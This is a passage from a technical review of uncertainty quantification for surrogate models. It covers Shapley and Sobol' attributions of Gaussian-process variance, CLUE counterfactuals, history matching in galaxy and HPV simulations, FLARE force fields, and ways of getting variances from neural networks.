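Fixing $x_1$ adds 3 if done first and 1 if done second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. Fixing $x_2$ adds 2 if done first and 0 if done second, so its value is 1. The two values sum to 3, the difference between the prediction of 4 and the average output of 1. Integrated gradients gave 3 and 1 because they compared the prediction with the output at $(0,0)$ instead of the average, so an attribution is meaningful only relative to its reference.

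*Explaining the Uncertain* (Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic, 2023) presents GP-SHAP, which applies the same calculation to a GP. The expected outputs are then jointly normal, and each Shapley value is a fixed weighted sum of them, so the Shapley values are also jointly normal. GP-SHAP gives the mean and standard deviation of each input's Shapley value, and the correlations between these values.

Chau and colleagues prove that the variance of a Shapley value is not, in general, the Shapley value of the variance. In the linear model where speed and angle rose together, fixing either input alone at $(1,1)$ gives an expected output with a variance of 0.5, while fixing both gives a variance of almost zero. If the Shapley rule divides this variance among the inputs, whichever input is fixed first adds 0.5 and the second removes 0.5, so each receives zero on average. But the Shapley value of each input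 has a variance of 0.5. An engineer who read that figure as the input's share of the predictive variance would look for a source of uncertainty when the prediction has almost none.

Chau and colleagues tested GP-SHAP on house prices in 20,640 Californian districts, with eight inputs. The standard deviations of the inputs' contributions differed, and generally fell when the researchers used all the data instead of a quarter of it. They also explained a GP that classified the tumours of 569 patients from 30 measurements. For one patient, "worst fractal dimension" and "worst perimeter" made contributions of similar average size, but the contribution of "worst fractal dimension" was much more uncertain.

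To rank measurements over all patients, Chau and colleagues averaged the absolute Shapley values, accounting for their uncertainty. This ranked "worst fractal dimension" above "worst concave points", while using only the mean Shapley values reversed the order. They present this as an advantage, but it can mislead, since an input can rank high just because its effect is poorly known. For example, a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has an average absolute value of 0.80.

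The number of subsets doubles with each added input and exceeds a billion for 30 inputs, so in practice users have to sample subsets. A variant called BayesGP-SHAP adds the resulting sampling error to the variance.

### Additive GPs and Sobol' indices

An additive GP makes attribution easier by splitting the function into a constant, a component for each input and a component for each interaction:

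$$f(x_1,x_2)=f_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+f_{12}(x_1,x_2)$$

This split is not unique with ordinary kernels, because a constant can move from $f_1$ to $f_2$ without changing the sum. The orthogonal additive kernel fixes this by requiring each component to average zero over each of its inputs. If input $i$ has density $p$, its kernel becomes

$$\tilde k_i(x,x')=k_i(x,x')-\frac{\int k_i(x,s)p(s)\,ds\int k_i(x',s)p(s)\,ds}{\iint k_i(s,t)p(s)p(t)\,ds\,dt}.$$

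This is the usual formula for conditioning a GP, except that it conditions on the function's average being zero instead of on the output of a run. For Lu and colleagues' function, the constant is 1 and the components are $x_1^2-1$, $2x_2$ and $-x_1x_2$. Their GP recovered these components from 1,000 noisy outputs.

A component's Sobol' index is its share of the output's variance as the inputs vary. The three components here have variances of 2, 1 and 0.25, so their indices are 61.5%, 30.8% and 7.7%. Splitting the interaction's 7.7% equally between the two inputs gives Shapley shares of 65.4% for $x_1$ and 34.6% for $x_2$. With an orthogonal kernel, these indices have exact formulas.

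Lu and colleagues compute the indices from the GP's mean and ignore the remaining uncertainty about the function. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) points out that such estimates are reliable only if the mean is accurate over the whole input domain. It also describes an alternative: draw many functions from the GP and compute the indices for each, which gives every index a mean and a variance.

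Sobol' indices divide the variance of the output among the inputs. Here "variance" means how much the output spreads as the inputs vary, whereas elsewhere in the GP literature it means the GP's predictive variance. The output's spread would be the same even if the surrogate matched the simulator perfectly and had no predictive variance. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) describes its global method as explaining the uncertainty, but the formula divides the spread of the GP's mean. An engineer can use this method to find which inputs matter most, but not where the surrogate is unreliable.

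Their main contribution is speed. Functional ANOVA, or FANOVA, is the statistical name for a decomposition into orthogonal components. Mohammadi and colleagues divide each component equally among its inputs, so input $i$ has the Shapley value

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{f_S(\mathbf x_S)}{|S|},$$

where $S$ ranges over the sets of inputs that include $i$. At $(2,1)$ the components are 3, 2 and −2, which gives 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, as before.

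With $d$ inputs there are $2^d$ components, but the computer does not have to list them. For three numbers, the sum of all products of pairs is

$$ab+ac+bc=\tfrac12\big[(a+b+c)^2-(a^2+b^2+c^2)\big].$$

Newton's identities extend this shortcut to products of any order. Mohammadi and colleagues use them to compute the exact mean and variance of the Shapley values in time proportional to $nd^2$ for $n$ runs. With 22 inputs, their method took 0.62 seconds, while a direct calculation of the means alone took more than 2,600 seconds. The direct calculation did not finish in five hours with 25 inputs, but their method took only a few seconds with 100.

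They also suggest using the joint distribution to estimate the probability that one input matters more than another. For example, if two independent Shapley values have means of 2 and 1.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, the probability that the first is larger in absolute value is only about 69%.

### The cost of additivity

The simplest additive kernel leaves out interactions, so the surrogate can predict a wrong value with zero uncertainty. Suppose the engineers run Lu and colleagues' function without noise at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and get 0, 1 and 2. Without an interaction, the output at $(1,1)$ would have to be $1+2-0=3$, so the GP predicts 3 with a standard deviation of zero, but the true output is 2.

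The attributions also have zero variance, although they are wrong. From the baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients for this GP assign 1 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$, but the correct values are 0.5 and 1.5.

Including interactions in the kernel makes the variance at $(1,1)$ positive again, but the standard version has one scale for all pairs of inputs, another for all triples, and so on, so it cannot give a strongly interacting pair its own scale. The full list of components is far too long to read. Shapley values summarise it but hide the interactions. An engineer who sees values of 2 and 1 at the query $(2,1)$ would not know that they include an interaction of −2.

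First-order Sobol' indices cover only the single-input components, so they ignore interactions. For the function $x_1x_2$ with independent, zero-mean inputs, both indices are zero, although the output depends on both inputs. In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, the Shapley version identified the influential inputs better than first-order Sobol' indices did.

Dividing the output's variance among the inputs also assumes that they vary independently. This assumption is often reasonable when engineers choose the runs, but less so for data such as medical measurements.

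### Dividing the predictive variance

To attribute the predictive variance itself, an engineer can apply the Shapley rule to the GP's variance formula. Take the earlier booster-like example, with one run that differs from the query in both Mach number and sideslip angle. Start at the run, where the variance is zero, and change one input at a time:

| Inputs changed to the query's values | Predictive variance |
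|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Sideslip angle | 0.15 |
| Mach number | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.98 |

Averaging over the two orders assigns 0.91 of the variance to Mach number and 0.08 to sideslip angle. These differ slightly from the total because of rounding. The split depends on the run chosen as the starting point, and with many runs there may be no obvious choice.

### CLUE and its successors

Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations, or CLUE, avoids dividing the variance. It looks for a small, plausible change to the input that would make the model more certain. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Getting a CLUE* for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights. Changing the input directly can produce meaningless results, such as an image full of noise about which the network happens to be certain. CLUE therefore searches among the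 inputs that a second neural network, trained to generate realistic data, can produce. This generator turns a short code $\mathbf z$ into an input $g(\mathbf z)$, and CLUE minimises

$$\mathcal L(\mathbf z)=H\big(g(\mathbf z)\big)+\lambda\lVert g(\mathbf z)-\mathbf x_0\rVert_1,$$

where $H$ is the model's uncertainty, $\mathbf x_0$ is the original input and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large changes. The search starts from the code for $\mathbf x_0$ and follows the gradient for at most 35 steps. The explanation is the difference between $\mathbf x_0$ and the input it finds.

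To test the method, Antorán and colleagues trained another generator on real data and treated it as the truth. They trained the Bayesian network on samples from this generator, then checked whether each counterfactual reduced the true noise or the network's error. Their score combines this reduction with the size of the change and runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). For epistemic uncertainty about handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, CLUE scored 0.26, a method that replaces selected pixels scored 0.38, and a single step along the gradient of the uncertainty scored 0.66. But on law school data with four inputs, the replacement method did better, scoring 0.36 to CLUE's 0.52. CLUE's advantage may therefore be small for a simulator with few inputs.

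Antorán and colleagues also asked machine learning students to predict whether the network would be certain about new cases. Those who saw CLUE's counterfactuals were right 82% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw randomly chosen examples.

Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, extend CLUE in three ways:

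- δ-CLUE starts many searches within a fixed distance of the original code, which gives several explanations but many near-duplicates.
- ∇-CLUE adds a reward for explanations that differ from one another.
- GLAM-CLUE learns one shift of the code for a whole group of inputs, such as all uncertain images of the digit 4, and applies it without a new search.

GLAM-CLUE took 0.024 seconds per digit instead of 4.68, after 17.6 seconds of training, and its explanations were about as good as CLUE's.

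A GP version of CLUE would need a differentiable measure of uncertainty and a definition of a plausible input. If the kernel is smooth, the predictive standard deviation is differentiable except at noise-free runs. For a simulator with a few independent settings, the permitted range of each setting may be enough to define plausible inputs, but inputs such as whole shapes or images would need a generator. Most of CLUE's computing time goes on evaluating the neural network's uncertainty, so GLAM-CLUE's speed would matter less for a GP with a hundred runs, whose uncertainty is quick to compute.

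In the booster-like example, moving the query closer to the run by 0.64 in Mach number would reduce the variance from 0.98 to 0.5. This is useful to a designer who can choose another flight condition. A ground crew with a booster already at an unplanned angle cannot change the query, so it would be more useful for them to know how one more run would affect the variance.

### Evaluating uncertainty attributions

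Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, propose a common set of tests for methods that attribute uncertainty to inputs. The tests cover five properties with eight metrics:

- Correctness: whether replacing the inputs with the highest attributions reduces the model's uncertainty.
- Consistency: whether repeated calculations give the same attributions.
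- Continuity: whether similar inputs get similar attributions.
- Compactness: whether the attributions concentrate on a few inputs.
- Conveyance: whether uncertainty introduced through an input shows up in the attribution to that input.

They tested neural networks that estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off neurons or connections and comparing the resulting predictions. They computed an attribution for each of these predictions and used the variance of the attributions as the uncertainty attribution. The table shows four of the metrics for a network that switched off neurons, trained to predict wine quality from 11 inputs. SHAP and LIME here estimate attributions from random samples.

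| Metric | Better score | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of rankings on repetition | Higher | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Uncertainty after replacing top inputs | Lower | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes | Lower | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Rise in rank of an input moved far from the data | Higher | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |

SHAP had the best score for sensitivity to small changes, although its rankings barely agreed from one repetition to the next. The correctness metric hardly separated the methods. Schiller and colleagues suggest this may be because replacing an input can move the case away from the training data and create new uncertainty. The conveyance metrics were almost uncorrelated with each other. The researchers conclude that no single metric is enough, because each captures a different aspect of quality and some are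 unreliable on particular datasets.

Their method uses the uncertainty of each attribution as that input's contribution to the predictive uncertainty. They justify this for attribution methods that are linear in the prediction and whose attributions add up to it. Even then, the variances of the attributions need not sum to the predictive variance, which also includes their covariances. In the linear example with speed and angle, the two attributions each have a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is −0.5. The entries of the covariance matrix sum to zero, which is the correct predictive variance, but this method would assign 0.5 to each input.

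### Whether attributions reveal a wrong kernel

The variance formulas for integrated gradients, GP-SHAP and the FANOVA method contain the inputs of the runs but not their outputs. In the earlier example, the run that hit the spike reduced the predictive standard deviation beside it. With only one input and a noise-free run at the baseline of 0, the attribution for a query beside the spike has the same standard deviation as the prediction, so the attribution also looks more certain after a run that contradicts the kernel.

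A GP version of CLUE would have the same weakness, since it would search for inputs with lower predictive variance. Antorán and colleagues explain only the most uncertain cases, about 20% of the total, so a confident but wrong prediction would get no explanation. The same problem can arise if a neural network transforms the inputs before they reach the kernel. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of surrogates for engineering simulations, notes that such a network may map unfamiliar inputs close to the training data, in which case the GP's variance would not rise.

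Schiller and colleagues' correctness metric would not detect a wrong kernel either, because it compares attributions with the model's own uncertainty. A method that perfectly attributed a badly wrong variance could score well. Antorán and colleagues' test could detect the error because it measures errors against a known truth, but engineers would need more runs of a real simulator to obtain that truth.

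The published experiments with GPs did not test whether the attributions change in a recognisable way when the kernel is wrong. Butler, Chau, Mohammadi and their colleagues all used squared-exponential kernels or approximations to them.

An additive GP can reveal one kind of error, a missing interaction. If the engineers fit a kernel with interactions and maximum likelihood gives the pairwise terms a large scale, the kernel without interactions was probably inadequate. They would need informative runs to see this. The simpler kernel fits the three runs at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ perfectly, but a fourth run at $(1,1)$ would return 2 instead of the predicted 3, which is impossible under that kernel. A large interaction does not show whether the kernel has the right smoothness.

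An engineer who wants to find which input is associated with errors that the kernel does not predict would have to attribute a quantity that depends on the outputs. Rivera's local ratio of squared error to stated variance is one candidate. If this ratio were high near Mach 1 at every sideslip angle, an attribution method applied to it would attribute the high values to speed, even where the GP's own variance was low.

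## How scientists act on the variance: galaxy models, disease models and force fields

Scientists use a surrogate's predictive variance to decide whether to discard an input, accept it or run the simulator there. Cosmologists have searched a space of 17 inputs this way, and epidemiologists a space of 33, each using only about 8,000 input settings. Materials scientists have modelled particular materials with far fewer quantum calculations, often a tenth as many. These results show that the variance can usefully guide these decisions. They are weaker evidence that the variance is the right size, because some of the decisions would have been the same if every variance had been four times as large.

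### The implausibility measure

History matching is a method for finding all the input settings at which a simulator's output is consistent with real observations. The name comes from the oil industry, where engineers adjust a model of a reservoir until it reproduces the reservoir's past production. Vernon, Goldstein and Bower (2014), in *Galaxy Formation*, describe how statisticians at Durham University extended the idea from finding one match to finding every match. They use a surrogate to give each input $x$ a score, called its implausibility:

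$$I^2(x)=\frac{\big(m(x)-z\big)^2}{\sigma^2(x)+\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

The numerator is the squared gap between the surrogate's prediction $m(x)$ and the observation $z$. The denominator is the sum of the surrogate's predictive variance, the variance of the observation error $e$, and the variance of the model discrepancy $\varepsilon$, which is the gap that would remain between the simulator and reality even at the best inputs.

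Scientists discard an input if $I(x)$ is above a cutoff, often 3. In *The Parameter Space of Galaxy Formation*, Bower, Vernon and colleagues (2010) justify the cutoff of 3 by the rule that any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. The errors therefore don't have to be normally distributed, but the variances have to be about right.

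Suppose the output is the logarithm of a galaxy count, the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 0.0753 and the observation error has one of 0.04. Three inputs might then score as follows:

| Input | Gap between prediction and observation | Surrogate's standard deviation | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.03 | 1.4 |

The scientists would discard A and keep B and C. B and C have the same implausibility, but the predicted output at C fits the observation, while the prediction at B fits poorly and may be wrong. The surrogate's variance makes up 85% of the denominator at B and 11% at C. If a run at B returned exactly the predicted output, the surrogate's variance there would fall to zero and the implausibility would rise to 3.5, so the scientists would discard B. A run at C that matched its prediction would raise the implausibility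 only from 1.4 to 1.5.

*Investigating Complex HPV Dynamics Using Emulation and History Matching* (Iskauskas, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the same two reasons for a low score and treats regions with high uncertainty as worth investigating further. The variance is therefore the stated reason for keeping B. Without the variance in the denominator, B would have scored 3.5 from the start, and the scientists would have discarded it without learning its true output.

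After discarding the implausible inputs, the scientists run the simulator at new inputs in the remaining region, fit new surrogates there and score the inputs again. Each repetition is called a wave. Bower and colleagues illustrate the process with a sine function and an observed value of −0.8. After six runs, several stretches of the input range were still plausible, mostly because the surrogate was uncertain there. Three more runs narrowed them to two short intervals around the inputs where the function equals −0.8.

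### Galaxy formation with GALFORM

GALFORM simulates how galaxies form inside clumps of dark matter. It has 17 uncertain inputs, such as the rate at which cold gas turns into stars, and one run takes about 20 hours. Researchers wanted its output to match the observed numbers of galaxies at different brightnesses. Bower and colleagues, who count 16 inputs, calculate that trying every combination of just five values per input would take more than 100 million years of processor time.

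Vernon and colleagues built a surrogate for each chosen output from a cubic polynomial for the broad trend and a GP for local deviations from it. They added a nugget to account for the inputs that had little effect. Bower and colleagues report a length scale of 0.35 for the first wave, with the inputs scaled to run from −1 to 1. The team set this value by judgement instead of maximum likelihood, and they describe the choice as deliberately more cautious than the usual estimates. This offers some protection against the overconfidence that Hadji and Szabó found with maximum likelihood.

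The team also had to decide how closely to expect GALFORM to match the real universe. They distorted the observed galaxy counts and asked an expert which of the resulting curves, if GALFORM had produced them, would justify rejecting its inputs. The acceptable range was about a factor of two wide. If that range covers two standard deviations on each side, one standard deviation is $\log_{10}(2)/4=0.0753$, the discrepancy used in the example above. The implausibility of an input therefore depends on an expert's opinion of the simulator as well as on the surrogate.

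The study proceeded in four waves, followed by a final set of runs:

| Wave | Runs | Inputs modelled in detail | Input space left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 993 | 5 | 14.9% |
| 2 | 1,414 | 8 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1,620 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2,011 | 10 | 0.26% |
| Final runs | 2,000 | – | 0.039% |

None of the 993 runs in the first wave matched the observations. In the early waves, the team ignored each input's highest score and used the second and third highest, because one inaccurate surrogate could have inflated the highest. The surrogates improved with each wave, partly because the runs were closer together and partly because the output was smoother over a smaller region.

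The team also used the variance to decide when to stop. After the fourth wave, the surrogates' variances were smaller than the discrepancy and observation error combined, so further runs could change the scores only slightly. Of the 2,000 final runs, 306 met a stricter cutoff of 2.5, all better than any match the cosmologists had found before. If matches occupy 0.039% of the space, random sampling would need about 780,000 runs to find that many, compared with about 8,000 in this study.

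The outside statistician van Dyk agreed in *Comment on Article by Vernon et al* (2010) that the new matches were much closer to the observed counts than earlier ones. Vernon, Goldstein and Bower add that they matched several sets of observations at once that others had thought incompatible. They credit this to a realistic allowance for the simulator's flaws, which comes from the discrepancy term, not the surrogate's variance.

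### Checking what gets discarded

The scientists waste runs on inputs they could have discarded if the surrogate's variance is too large, but they may discard good inputs and never return to them if it is too small. For example, if the surrogate's standard deviation at input A should have been 0.10 instead of 0.03, the correct implausibility would be 2.3, and A should have been kept.

*Emulator diagnostics*, a tutorial on history matching, lists three standard checks on separate validation runs. The first two compare the surrogate's errors with its stated uncertainty. The third tests whether the surrogate puts inputs on the correct side of the implausibility cutoff. This check bears most directly on the decision to discard inputs, since a surrogate with imperfect coverage may still discard only bad ones.

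Vernon and colleagues made 200 diagnostic runs in each wave. These could reveal poor predictions in general, but in the first wave they could hardly test whether the surrogates would discard a good input. If only 0.039% of the input space gives a match, 200 evenly spread runs have less than an 8% chance of including a match.

### HPV and a simulator with random outputs

Iskauskas and colleagues applied history matching to HPVsim, which simulates how human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through a population and how infections progress to cervical cancer. They varied 33 inputs and compared 22 outputs, including cancer cases by age and the shares of cases caused by different types of the virus, with data from a low- or middle-income country.

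HPVsim is random, so two runs with the same inputs give different numbers of cancers. The team ran it 16 times at each input setting in the early waves, and 32 and then 50 times in later ones. They fitted surrogates to the mean and variance of the output across repeats. The random error in an average of 16 independent repeats is a quarter of the spread between single runs, and with 50 repeats it is about a seventh. The repeats reduced the aleatoric uncertainty in the average, and runs at new inputs reduced the epistemic uncertainty.

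Each wave used 495 input settings, 330 for fitting and 165 for validation. The team also validated the surrogates on a few acceptable runs found by hand, which helps because matches are rare. When a surrogate failed its checks, they increased its prior variance, changed its overall trend or added runs where it had done badly. If it still failed, they left out that output until the next wave. The good results therefore can't be credited to the original GP formula alone, because the team acted on a variance they had tested and corrected.

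After 16 waves, the remaining region was about $10^{-16}$ of the original volume. The study used 8,000 input settings and 180,000 runs including repeats, and 802 of the settings matched all the data. By then, the surrogates' variances averaged only 4% of the other uncertainties. At that ratio, if a surrogate's true standard deviation were twice the stated one, the implausibility would be only about 6% too high. The variance matters much more in early waves, when it can dominate the implausibility's denominator and the scientists discard most of the space.

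The team compared their results with those of HPVsim's built-in optimiser, which needs 1,000 to 10,000 runs to find one locally best fit. They estimate that the optimiser would have needed at least 80,000 input settings to find a similar number of matches. The matches from history matching also fit better by the optimiser's own measure and covered a wider range of plausible inputs. But the two methods differ in more than whether they use a variance, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the variance contributed.

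The range of matching runs affects health advice. In these runs, the most common time from infection to cancer was 21 years for HPV16, the most severe type, and 28 or 29 years for the others. Iskauskas and colleagues conclude that screening should focus on ages 15 to 24. If an overconfident surrogate had discarded good inputs in an early wave, the estimated times could have looked more certain than the data justify.

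### Force fields that request their own data

Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move by repeatedly calculating the force on each atom and moving them all a tiny step. Density functional theory (DFT), a method based on quantum mechanics, gives accurate forces but is too slow for long simulations. A force field is a faster model that predicts the forces. On-the-fly learning trains a force field during the simulation, running new DFT calculations when the model's uncertainty is high.

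Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues (2019), in *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events*, developed a program called FLARE that does this with a GP. Its kernel compares the distances within pairs and triplets of atoms. At each step, FLARE compares the predictive standard deviation $\sigma$ of every force, excluding noise, with the GP's noise standard deviation $\sigma_n$. It accepts the predictions if

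$$\sigma\le c\,\sigma_n$$

for every force, where $c$ is a number set by the user. Otherwise it runs DFT, adds the most uncertain atoms and their surroundings to the training data, re-estimates the hyperparameters and continues.

Here the "noise" is mostly error from effects the kernel cannot represent, such as those of distant atoms or of interactions among four atoms. More data would not reduce this error, although a richer kernel might. With $c=1$, FLARE therefore requests a calculation when the estimated uncertainty from missing data exceeds the estimated error from the model's simplifications. When the simulation pauses, a researcher can find out which atom caused the pause and that the training data contained too few examples similar to that atom's surroundings.

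Silver iodide was one of the hardest tests. Above 420 K, its silver ions move through the crystal almost as they would through a liquid. Vandermause and colleagues simulated 48 atoms for 15 picoseconds with $c=2$, raising the temperature twice. FLARE made only 39 DFT calls. They then used the finished force field to simulate 10,976 atoms at ten temperatures. The silver ions began to diffuse rapidly between 400 and 450 K, in agreement with experiment. The energy barrier to their movement was 0.107 electronvolts, compared with 0.114 from DFT-driven simulation and 0.093 from experiment.

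In *Uncertainty-Aware Molecular Dynamics from Bayesian Active Learning for Phase Transformations*, Xie, Vandermause and colleagues (2022) used a later version of FLARE to simulate silicon carbide. As they raised the pressure, the crystal suddenly collapsed into a denser structure. The uncertainty spiked at the same moment, because the training data contained neither the new structure nor the transition to it, and the spike triggered new DFT calculations.

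### Setting the threshold

A higher threshold requires fewer calculations but allows more error. In the silver iodide run, Vandermause and colleagues link the higher threshold to a delay of about a picosecond between the first rise in temperature and the next DFT call. Xie and colleagues define their threshold relative to the average uncertainty over the training data.

FLARE's threshold also changes during the simulation. When Vandermause and colleagues melted a simulated aluminium crystal, the estimated noise rose sharply because the liquid was harder to model. The threshold rose with it, so FLARE needed about as many calls for the liquid as for the solid, and fewer than 100 in total. The rising threshold limits the computation, but it also lets FLARE accept larger uncertainties where the model is worse.

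A threshold can work even if the variance badly understates the error. In another test, Vandermause and colleagues trained a GP on one slightly distorted aluminium crystal and applied it to increasingly distorted ones. The uncertainty rose above the noise level as soon as the distortion exceeded that of the training data, so FLARE would have triggered a calculation. For very large distortions, the uncertainty levelled off at its prior value while the error kept growing, so the GP substantially underestimated the error.

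Acting on the variance works only if the variance is related to the error. Vandermause and colleagues mention an earlier on-the-fly method whose GP uncertainty did not correlate with the true error, so its developers had to check the model with DFT calculations instead.

### Where the savings hold

In *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (October 2026), Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin reviewed more than seventy studies. "Active learning" here means choosing new training data by a criterion such as uncertainty or diversity. They found the strongest evidence that it reduces the number of calculations when researchers have a fixed accuracy target for one material and one task. Active learning often needed between ten and several thousand times fewer calculations than training on simulations driven entirely by DFT.

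They caution that such savings do not show that the uncertainty is calibrated, or that the model will work for other structures or properties. The data are chosen because they are unusual, so they don't represent the conditions in which researchers will use the model. A simulation also has to reach an unfamiliar structure before the model's uncertainty can trigger a calculation. In one liquid electrolyte, the model still paired lithium ions that should have stayed apart after its average error had levelled off, and researchers needed several more rounds of data to correct this.

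The usual baseline makes the savings hard to attribute to the variance. Successive steps of a DFT-driven simulation are nearly identical, so even a simple rule such as keeping every hundredth step would save many calculations. One study in the review tested such a rule in a simulation of lithium. The rule used 1,500 extra calculations, and the simulation still failed. A method that requested data only when a structure lay outside the range of the training set needed about 50 extra calculations and had no failures. This method was not a GP, but its criterion depends only on the inputs, as a GP's variance does when its hyperparameters are fixed. Shapeev, one of the review's authors, helped develop the method.

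Comparisons between selecting training data by GP variance and selecting it at random give mixed results. Vandermause and colleagues trained two GPs on a five-element alloy, adding 20 atomic environments from each of 39 structures. The GP trained on the most uncertain environments had lower errors than the one trained on random environments. But Holzenkamp and colleagues found that choosing molecular configurations by GP variance usually gave a higher average error than choosing them at random. Chepkasov and colleagues also cite a case in which random sampling did better.

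*Active Learning Strategies for Efficient Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials Across Diverse Material Systems* (2026) compares random selection with selection by uncertainty, by diversity and by a mixture of the two, using an ensemble of neural networks and five random seeds. According to the review, selection by diversity was the most consistently competitive strategy, and for titanium oxides it reduced the error by 10.9% compared with random selection. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to uncertainty may therefore come from covering the input space.

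Chepkasov and colleagues call for comparisons that keep the starting model, the training procedure and the number of new calculations the same. Most studies include no such comparison, so their results do not show how much the variance contributed. Even a fair comparison would not test whether the variance is the right size. If every variance in FLARE's GP, including the noise, were four times as large, the predictions would stay the same and both sides of the threshold rule would double, so FLARE would request DFT at the same steps. History matching is more sensitive to the size because it adds the surrogate's variance to two other variances that do not change with it.

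Vandermause and colleagues checked the size of their model's predicted uncertainties on ten aluminium crystals, each with a missing atom, and report that most errors were within two standard deviations. They do not give the percentage in their discussion of the test, but it would be about 95% if the errors were normally distributed and the uncertainties calibrated.

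## Comparisons with neural surrogates

Engineers often use a neural network as a surrogate when there are too many runs or outputs for a Gaussian process (GP). An ordinary network returns a prediction without a variance, so engineers need another method to estimate it, and the common methods measure different things. In one crash study, intervals that should have covered about 95% of the true values covered 42% with one method and 100% with another. In direct comparisons, GPs usually predicted more accurately on problems with few inputs. Their uncertainty also rose more reliably away from the data, but their intervals were not consistently better calibrated.

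### How a neural network gets a variance

A neural network computes its prediction $f(x;\theta)$ using weights $\theta$, which can number in the millions. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the predictions fit the simulator runs. Different starting weights usually lead to different networks that fit about equally well.

A deep ensemble makes use of those differences. The engineer trains $M$ networks from different random starts, takes their average as the prediction and uses their spread as the variance:

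$$\bar f(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M f_m(x),\qquad \sigma^2(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2$$

The variance is high at inputs where networks that agree on the existing runs make different predictions.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. During training, dropout switches off each hidden unit at random with probability $p$, which prevents the network from relying too much on any one unit. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction. The engineer computes the prediction many times, with different units switched off, and uses the spread of the results as the variance.

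A simple case shows what this variance depends on. Suppose dropout applies only to the last hidden layer, where unit $i$ contributes $c_i(x)$ to the prediction, and the remaining units are scaled up to keep the average prediction the same. The variance is then

$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i(x)^2.$$

With $p=0.1$ and a prediction of 10, the standard deviation is 0.33 if 100 units contribute 0.1 each and 1.05 if ten units contribute 1 each. The variance therefore depends on how widely the network spreads its prediction over its units. The formula doesn't include the number of runs or the distance to the nearest run, so these can affect the variance only through the trained weights.

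Variational inference treats the weights themselves as uncertain. The exact posterior distribution of the weights is too complicated to compute, so the engineer chooses a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$, usually a normal one, and adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(\text{data}\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the runs. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises a $q$ that is far from the prior $p(\theta)$. The engineer then draws weights from $q$ and measures the spread of the resulting predictions. A normal $q$ covers the weights around a single solution, so this spread leaves out other solutions that fit the runs equally well. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the posterior itself but is much slower.

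A Laplace approximation starts from a network that has already been through ordinary training. For small changes from the trained weights $\hat\theta$, the network is nearly linear in its weights:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\hat\theta)+\mathbf g(x)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

Here $\mathbf g(x)$ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. The earlier formula for a linear model now applies, with gradients in place of inputs. If the weights have prior covariance $\Sigma$, the noise variance is $\sigma_n^2$ and the rows of $G$ are the gradients at the runs, then

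$$\sigma^2(x)=\mathbf g(x)^\top\left(\Sigma^{-1}+\frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}G^\top G\right)^{-1}\mathbf g(x).$$

Linearising the trained network turns it into an approximate GP, because a GP with the kernel $k(x,x')=\mathbf g(x)^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf g(x')$ has exactly the same variance as the linearised network. As with any GP, an engineer can trace the variance back to missing runs and calculate how another run would change it. Under this kernel, two inputs are close if the same weights control the predictions at both. Training determines those weights, so the simulator's outputs affect the kernel.

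Linearising also works for neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another, such as an initial flow field to a later one. The result is a GP over output functions, which describes how errors at different places in the field are correlated. The main difficulty is the size of the matrix in the variance formula, which would have about 36 trillion entries for a network with six million weights. Users therefore approximate the matrix or treat only some of the weights as uncertain.

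| Method | What it requires | What the variance measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Training several networks | Disagreement between separately trained networks |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Training with dropout | Sensitivity of one network to losing units |
| Variational inference | A different training objective | Spread of the weights around one solution |
| Laplace approximation | A trained network and its data | Freedom that the runs leave in the weights |

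Only the Laplace approximation is strictly post-hoc, because it leaves the trained network unchanged and needs no further training. Dropout and variational inference change how the network learns. An ensemble uses the same training procedure but repeats it several times. Nguyen, Serino and colleagues (2026), in *GeoQ*, classify ensembles as "non-intrusive" for this reason, although an engineer with only one trained network would have to train more to form an ensemble.

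### Dropout in a gap between data

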